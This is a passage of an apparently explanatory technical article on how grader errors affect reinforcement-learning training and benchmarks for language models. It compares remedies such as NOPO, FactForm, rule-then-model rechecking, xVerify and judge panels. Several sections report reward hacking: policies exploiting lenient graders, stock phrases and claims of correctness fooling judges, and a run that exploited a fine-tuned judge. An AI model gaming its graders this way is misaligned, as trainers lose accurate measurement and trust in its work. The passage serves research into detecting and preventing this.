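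*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) reports a broader comparison, in which researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model with seven flawed graders. The task was to comply with written policies, and a program could compute the exact reward. Flaws were harmless if they kept better responses ranked above worse ones, as the LLM judge's did. The model exploited graders that gave credit too easily. Errors therefore make an LLM judge exploitable only if they give some worse answer a higher reward than a better one, or at least the same reward for less work.

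### Using a trusted grader part of the time

If an accurate grader is too expensive to use throughout training, a trainer can use it on some of the steps. Egashira and colleagues alternated between a flawed grader and a perfect one. When the flawed grader alone had caused a plateau, using the perfect one on every tenth step mostly resulted in a delay instead. With the "python" error, the policy still collapsed at that frequency, though somewhat more slowly. To prevent the collapse, they had to use the perfect grader on every second step.

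In most cases the policy learned to combine the trigger with correct work, which both graders accepted. The flawed grader then accepted every answer and gave no signal, so the policy learned only on the steps with the perfect grader. The flawed grader may therefore contribute little after the first few dozen steps. A fair test of alternation would compare it with a run that keeps only the steps with the perfect grader, which would take less compute.

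The experiment also had a perfect grader, which most tasks lack. A strong LLM judge or human graders could replace it, but they have exploitable errors of their own, and training would consistently reward the policy for finding answers that pass both graders.

### Learning only from rejections

Another response is to stop rewarding accepted answers. In Negative-Only Policy Optimization (NOPO), Xu and colleagues treat an acceptance as the absence of a detected error rather than as proof that an answer is right. The method works as follows:

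1. The policy writes 16 answers to a question, and the grader accepts or rejects each one.
2. The trainer makes the rejected answers less likely and gives the accepted ones no direct push.
3. It multiplies the update by the share of answers that the grader accepted. If the grader accepts 4 of the 16, the 12 rejections count at a quarter of full strength. If it rejects all 16, the policy learns nothing from that question.
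4. It weakens the push on an answer that has already become much less likely than under the starting model.

The third step is included because the policy learns from a rejection what to avoid but not what to do instead. If all the answers failed, the probability taken from them might go to other answers that are just as bad.

Xu and colleagues tested NOPO with public unit tests for programs, a format check for logic-puzzle answers, and an LLM that looked for errors without a reference answer. The table shows the share of CodeContests programming problems that Qwen3-4B solved at least once in a given number of attempts, judged by a fuller set of tests.

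| Training | 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 512 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0% | 41.2% | 51.1% |
| GRPO | 37.2% | 43.8% | 48.5% |
| NOPO | 26.9% | 50.5% | 67.0% |

NOPO is much better than GRPO with many attempts, because it leaves the policy's answers more varied, but clearly worse with one attempt, which is what matters to most users. On a second programming benchmark, NOPO's single-attempt score was slightly below the untrained model's. The table shows results on the problems the policies trained on, but NOPO also did better than GRPO on programming benchmarks it had not trained on.

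NOPO reduced lenient errors where the tests caught most faulty programs. Before training, 20.7% of the CodeContests programs that passed the public tests were wrong. That share fell to 16.6% after NOPO and rose after GRPO. On the OlympiadBench mathematics problems, the LLM accepted most wrong solutions, which left few rejections to learn from. NOPO finished 0.9 points ahead of GRPO with one model and 0.5 points behind with another.

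NOPO also leaves some incentive to exploit a lenient error. When training makes rejected answers less likely, all other answers become more likely, including wrong ones that the judge accepts. With a judge like the one in Zhao's experiment, which accepts a contentless phrase nine times in ten, training would push down genuine attempts more often than the phrase unless at least nine in ten of those attempts passed. Nobody appears to have tested this.

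The method suits graders whose rejections are reliable. Public unit tests qualify, since a program that fails a valid test is wrong. Rule-based answer checkers often do not, because most of their errors are strict. Their rejections also become less reliable as the policy improves. If a checker rejects 7% of correct answers and accepts 1% of wrong ones, about 2% of its rejections are mistakes when the policy is right 20% of the time, but 39% are when the policy is right 90% of the time. As it improved, a policy trained only on those rejections would increasingly unlearn correct answers, or at least the ways of writing them that the checker cannot parse.

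## Ways to make a grader err less

NOPO changes how training uses the grader's verdicts but leaves the grader alone. Other remedies change the grader, or the questions and references it works with. Giving an LLM judge the reference answer greatly improves its accuracy, and statistical correction can then fix an average score, though not the individual verdicts. Further gains are harder to get. Most remedies reduce mainly one kind of error, and several increase the other.

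### Better references and narrower questions

If a grader rejects correct answers because the reference list is incomplete, people can check the rejected answers against the facts and add the correct ones to the list. This reduces strict errors for every grader that uses the list, from exact match to an LLM judge. In the EVOUNA comparison, gaps in the references accounted for most of the yes-or-no judge's 20% strict rate, so a better list would have helped much more than a better matcher.

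A longer list can also increase lenient errors. Each mistaken addition makes the grader accept that wrong answer every time, and with more entries, a classifier such as BEM is more likely to match a wrong answer to one of them. Old entries need checking too. Feng and colleagues audited the lists for 52 of their pilot questions and found 11 partly wrong. The main drawback is the labour, which recurs because the list covers only answers that somebody has already checked, and a new model may give others. Benchmark owners can do this work for a few hundred questions, but few developers could do it for a training set of 50,000.

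Question writers can avoid much of the problem by asking only questions with one answer. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) describe how they do this for ArXivMath, a monthly set of questions based on new mathematics papers. A language model reads the abstracts and discards about 95% of the papers. It then writes a question and answer from the full text of each remaining paper. In a further pass, it checks that the answer is unique, that the paper supports it, and that the question includes every definition a solver needs. A person reviews the questions that pass. One edition takes about $100 in model calls and a day of human work, and the August 2026 edition had 57 questions.

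Unique answers make both kinds of error less likely, since there are few valid alternatives to reject and few vague answers to argue about. Dekoninck and colleagues originally graded with an algebra program, but it needed more manual intervention as the problems got harder. In August 2026 they replaced it with an LLM judge, which graded 99.65% of the responses to all earlier editions correctly. They do not report its lenient and strict errors separately, but a 0.35% error rate could shift the overall average by at most 0.35 points in either direction.

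Limiting a test to questions that are easier to grade narrows what it can measure. ArXivMath cannot measure whether a model can write a proof, and Chandak and colleagues had to drop more than half of their exam questions to get a set with specific, unique answers.

### FactForm: looking up what the references omit

Feng and colleagues designed FactForm for benchmarks whose references are incomplete. It trusts a match with a reference, and otherwise it looks for facts elsewhere. It works as follows:

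1. A language model writes up to three Wikipedia searches based on the question alone. A program keeps about 4,000 characters of the results, and the model condenses them into a short factual note. If the passages don't settle the question, the grader goes on without a note.
2. The model reads the question, the references, the note and the answer, and fills in a form with five fields. They cover whether the answer commits to one candidate, how it relates to the references, whether the note supports it, whether the model's own knowledge supports it, and whether it contains a false statement about what the question asks. The model skips any field it doesn't need.
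3. A program converts the form into a score using a fixed table.
4. If the answer contains a false statement about what the question asks, the program multiplies the score by 0.25. The final score is 90% this result and 10% the model's own estimate of the probability that a careful fact-checker would accept the answer.

| Result of the form | Score |
|---|---|
| No real answer | 0 |
| Several candidates, none chosen | 0.25 |
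| Matches a reference | 1 |
| No match, but the note supports it | 1 |
| No match, and the note contradicts it | 0 |
| Less specific than the references, note doesn't settle it | 0.85 |
| Only some of the items requested, note doesn't settle it | 0.6 |
| Different from the references, note doesn't settle it | 0.75, 0.5 or 0, depending on whether the model thinks it correct, is unsure or thinks it wrong |

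The search does not use the answer being graded, so a confident wrong answer cannot bias the search towards evidence that supports it. The grader can also reuse one note for every answer to the same question.

For the question about Ohio's largest city, the form records that "Columbus" differs from the outdated references but that the note supports it, so the table gives it a score of 1. The yes-or-no judge saw only the references and scored it 0.

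On the EVOUNA answers labelled against the facts, FactForm had a balanced error of 7.7%, compared with 11.2% for the best of the eight other graders. The table also includes two variants that help explain the gain. Their lenient errors are calculated from the published balanced and strict errors.

| Grader | Lenient error | Strict error | Balanced error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no judge, references only | 2.7% | 19.8% | 11.2% |
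| Yes-or-no judge, references and note | 0.6% | 18.4% | 9.5% |
| FactForm without the note | 5.9% | 11.5% | 8.7% |
| FactForm | 7.3% | 8.2% | 7.7% |

FactForm more than halved the strict error but nearly tripled the lenient error. About 2.5 of the 3.5 points of reduction in strict error came without the looked-up note, and the note added the rest. Without the note, FactForm can still use information from the model's training, whereas the yes-or-no judge was instructed to use only the evidence supplied. Giving the note to the yes-or-no judge barely reduced its strict errors, perhaps because it still had the outdated references and no instruction on which source to trust.

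The note can also introduce lenient errors. One question asks which number on the Beaufort wind scale equates to a gale. The reference answer is 8, and the answer being graded was 9. The note loosely described a gale as spanning forces 8 and 9, so FactForm scored the wrong answer 0.98.

When the references are complete, simple matching is hard to improve on. On the answers that EVOUNA marks correct, the yes-or-no judge's balanced error was 19.2% and FactForm's was 24.4%. FactForm's advantage also depends on the model that fills in the form. With GPT-6.1 Terra, FactForm's balanced error was 7.1% and the ordinary judges' was about 5% on the 285 labelled answers that every grader scored. This difference is within the margin of error. FactForm costs about $0.0034 per answer, roughly four times as much as an ordinary judge.

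FactForm is also unsuitable for a benchmark that requires answers to follow its references, as some tests with deliberately false references do. By that standard, accepting Columbus is a lenient error. Feng and colleagues did not test FactForm as a training reward. A policy trained that way might learn to give answers that the note does not settle and the model wrongly accepts.

### Rules first, then a model

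Rule-based checkers are usually right when they accept an answer, so developers often keep those verdicts and have a language model recheck only the rejected answers. This takes fewer model calls than sending every answer to the model.

Suppose the rules have lenient rate l and strict rate s. Among the answers that the rules reject, the model accepts a share a of the wrong ones and a share c of the correct ones. The combined grader then has:

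- strict rate = s × (1 − c)
- lenient rate = l + (1 − l) × a

A model that rechecks only the answers that the rules rejected can only turn rejections into acceptances. Each such change removes a strict error if the answer is correct and adds a lenient one if it is wrong. The combined strict rate therefore cannot exceed the rules' strict rate, s, and the combined lenient rate cannot fall below the rules' lenient rate, l.

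When a model rechecks the answers that the rules reject, Youden's J rises only if s × c is greater than (1 − l) × a. Here s is the share of correct answers the rules reject, c is the share of those the model recovers, l is the share of wrong answers the rules accept, and a is the share of the remaining wrong answers the model accepts. In mathematics, where the rules reject about 7% of correct answers, a model that recovers half of them gains 3.5 points of J, but loses all of that gain if it accepts about 3.5% of the wrong answers it rechecks. On the general-science questions where Math-Verify rejected 53% of correct answers, the same model could accept up to about 26% of the wrong ones before J fell. Rechecking is therefore most valuable where the rules reject the most correct answers.

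A second grader can instead recheck only acceptances. This can remove lenient errors but adds strict ones, so it suits a judge that accepts too much.

TinyV is a 1.5-billion-parameter model that rechecks answers that Prime Verifier rejects and replies with a single word. Xu and colleagues trained it on 159,000 examples, half of them correct answers. They had found that Prime Verifier rejected all eight of the policy's answers to about half of the questions early in training. When language models reviewed those answers, they found no correct answer for about 35% of all questions. On the other 15%, the policy had found a correct answer but learned nothing from it.

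Training with TinyV raised the average score on four tests by 2.6 points for one model and 2.8 for another. The gains, in percentage points, were uneven:

| Test | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| HardVerify-Math | +10.0 | +6.4 |
| MATH | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| AMC | −1.2 | +4.8 |
| Olympiad | +0.8 | −1.0 |

HardVerify-Math consists of 250 questions that Xu and colleagues selected because Prime Verifier wrongly rejects answers to them. Without that test, the average gains are 0.2 and 1.6 points. The training questions were also ones on which Prime Verifier had made strict errors, so the gains would probably be smaller with an ordinary training set.

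However, the three other tests may understate the benefit. Prime Verifier graded them, so a policy got no credit for correct answers that only a more flexible grader would accept. An LLM graded HardVerify-Math, which avoids this problem but may have accepted some wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi point out that nobody has reported TinyV's lenient rate.

Huang and colleagues used the same arrangement with Math-Verify and an untrained 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model. This raised the policy's average mathematics score by 2.3 points over Math-Verify alone. Training took 25.7% longer, whereas TinyV added 6%. Much of the difference probably comes from the reasoning the model writes before each verdict. A version of TinyV that reasoned first performed about as well as the ordinary one, but training with it took 54 hours instead of 19.

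During training, the rules don't stop the policy from exploiting the model's grading errors, because every answer the rules reject goes on to the model. One of Huang's runs failed this way with the fine-tuned judge.

### Trained graders

A developer can also train a model to compare answers. In *xVerify*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) collected 191,600 responses from 19 language models to questions from 24 datasets, then selected about 37,000 for training. GPT-4o labelled each response twice with different prompts. People checked the harder mathematics problems and the cases where the two labels disagreed.

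Chen and colleagues then added variations so that the grader would learn to ignore differences in form. They rewrote mathematical answers in equivalent ways, changed option letters to numerals, and applied more than 1,000 patterns to the sentence that states the final answer. These variations mainly target strict errors. They trained 14 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and all were more than 95% accurate, even on datasets left out of training. The 3-billion-parameter version did better overall than GPT-4o.

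Huang and colleagues tested several graders as a second step after Math-Verify, using answers to DeepScaleR problems. The strict rate and the number of wrong acceptances in the table are for the combined grader, calculated from its published precision and recall. The last column shows how often the second grader, on its own, accepted a wrong answer preceded by a claim that the answer was correct.

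| Second grader | Strict rate | Wrong answers accepted per 1,000 correct answers | Fooled by the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.5% | 5 | – |
| Small reasoning model, untrained | 3.2% | 14 | 21.7% |
| The same model, fine-tuned | 2.7% | 17 | 35.0% |
| xVerify, 3 billion parameters | 2.3% | 8 | 0.2% |
| General-Verifier | 1.3% | 6 | 22.1% |

All four graders reduced strict errors and inevitably added some lenient ones. The lenient rate depends on the number of wrong answers. Adding the untrained model would raise J from 0.93 to 0.95 if half of the answers were correct. If nine in ten were correct, the same nine extra lenient errors would be spread over far fewer wrong answers, and J would fall from 0.89 to 0.84.

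General-Verifier was the most accurate second grader tested, but xVerify was much harder to fool. Huang and colleagues think this is because xVerify gives its verdict directly, while the others first write out reasoning that a misleading answer can influence. They recommend using graders like xVerify for training, though their only evidence from training is one successful run with xVerify.

Two benchmarks for graders are called VerifyBench. Gupta and Joshi report that on the harder questions in one of them, general-purpose models lose about 20 points of accuracy while the best graders lose about 8. On the other, specialised graders were more accurate than general-purpose models but tended to reject valid variants of an answer, which is a strict error. *CompassVerifier*, which introduces a trained grader, found that when existing graders disagreed about an answer, it was usually wrong, so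 the graders that accepted it were too lenient.

### Why better grading added only 0.8 points

xVerify is far more accurate than Math-Verify on a fixed set of answers, yet Gupta and Joshi report that using it as the reward improved the trained model by only 0.8 points. Several explanations are plausible, and no experiment has separated them.

A policy can learn to avoid many of the errors that xVerify corrects. In the xVerify experiment, the policy trained with Math-Verify learned to put its answers in a box, where the checker could find them. Every missing box counts against Math-Verify on a fixed set of answers, but the problem can disappear after a few steps of training.

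Math-Verify also leaves little room for improvement on ordinary mathematics problems. Its strict rate is about 7% and its lenient rate about 1%, so its J is 0.92. If its errors were random, a perfect grader would make the average training signal only about 9% stronger. If a rule-based checker also grades the final test, the test scores may not show all of that benefit, as may have happened with TinyV.

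Accuracy still matters when a grader is poor. In experiments with one VerifyBench, training with judges at most 81% accurate made a policy worse than before training, while judges at least 92% accurate improved it. Above that level, whether the policy can exploit the remaining errors may matter more than how many there are.

### Panels of judges

Another remedy is to ask several judges and combine their verdicts. The effect depends on the voting rule and on whether the judges make the same mistakes. Suppose three judges each have a lenient rate and a strict rate of 10%. If their errors are independent, the panel's rates are:

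| The panel accepts an answer if | Lenient rate | Strict rate |
|---|---|---|
| All three judges accept it | 0.1% | 27.1% |
| At least two accept it | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| At least one accepts it | 27.1% | 0.1% |

Only the majority vote reduces both lenient and strict errors. The other two voting rules reduce one kind of error but increase the other. A rule-based check followed by a model works like a panel of two in which either can accept. If all three judges make exactly the same mistakes, both error rates stay at 10% under every voting rule, so using three judges is no more accurate than using one.

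Judges on real panels can make many of the same errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on a different task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each item had labels from 100 people, and the majority label counted as correct. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item on average.

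The number of independent votes that a panel is worth is approximately

k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges. Kohli measured a φ of 0.391, so nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 votes. Five were worth almost as much, 1.96, and at that correlation no number of judges could exceed 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

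The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and about 94% for nine independent judges with the same error rates. On two other datasets, the panel did worse than its best member, by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Giving more weight to the more accurate judges closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting.

Some of these shared errors may be disputes about the right label, because Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, but that disagreement explained only a small part of the gap on the main dataset. The result may not carry over exactly to grading short answers, though judges there can also share errors, since those that read the same incomplete references will tend to reject the same correct answers. Feng and colleagues note that averaging cannot remove an error that all the judges share. Running one judge repeatedly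 also leaves its consistent mistakes in place.

A panel is still useful when nobody knows which judge is best. Kohli could identify the best judge only by comparing all nine with human labels, and the best judge varied by dataset. An evaluator without labels risks choosing a poor judge, and a majority vote reduces that risk. If there are enough labels to find a good judge, using that judge alone may work better.

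### What a grader report should contain

Readers can tell which of these remedies a grader needs only if the evaluator reports how the grader works and errs. Gupta and Joshi propose a reporting protocol for training studies, and most of it applies equally to benchmarks. The table applies the main items to Feng's yes-or-no judge, which is better documented than most.

| What to report | Feng's yes-or-no judge |
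|---|---|
| Grader, version and settings | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with reasoning enabled, temperature 1, average of two runs |
| Prompt | Published in full |
| Labels | 384 answers that people judged against the facts |
| Lenient rate | 2.7%, from 112 wrong answers |
| Strict rate | 19.8%, from 272 correct answers |
| Answers without a verdict | 0.5% of 998 |
| Error rates for each evaluated model | Not reported |
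| Probe results | Not reported |

A grader's name is not enough to identify it, because its verdicts also depend on its settings, version and prompt. Math-Verify gave different verdicts under two settings on half of Xin's rewrites, and a company can change a hosted model without notice. Feng and colleagues therefore recorded the identifier that DeepSeek attaches to each response, which would have revealed a change during the study. The prompt matters just as much, because a sentence about partial credit or completeness can shift errors from lenient to strict or the reverse.

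Evaluators should measure both error rates on answers from the models they are evaluating. Rates measured on an older model can be badly wrong for a newer one, and a single average across several models can hide differences that reverse a ranking. Evaluators should also report the number of labelled answers behind each rate. If a grader accepts 5 of 100 wrong answers, the 95% interval for its lenient rate runs from about 2% to 11%.

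Evaluators who probe a judge should report which responses they tested, on how many questions, and what share the judge accepted, since a judge that rejects a blank response may still accept a stock phrase. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both error rates at the start and end of training, and tracking a more trusted grader's verdicts alongside the reward. Huang and colleagues used that comparison to discover that their policy was exploiting the fine-tuned judge.

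Publishing the responses themselves lets other researchers regrade them later with a better grader. Dekoninck and colleagues do this for ArXivMath, and used their stored responses to test the new judge on every earlier edition.
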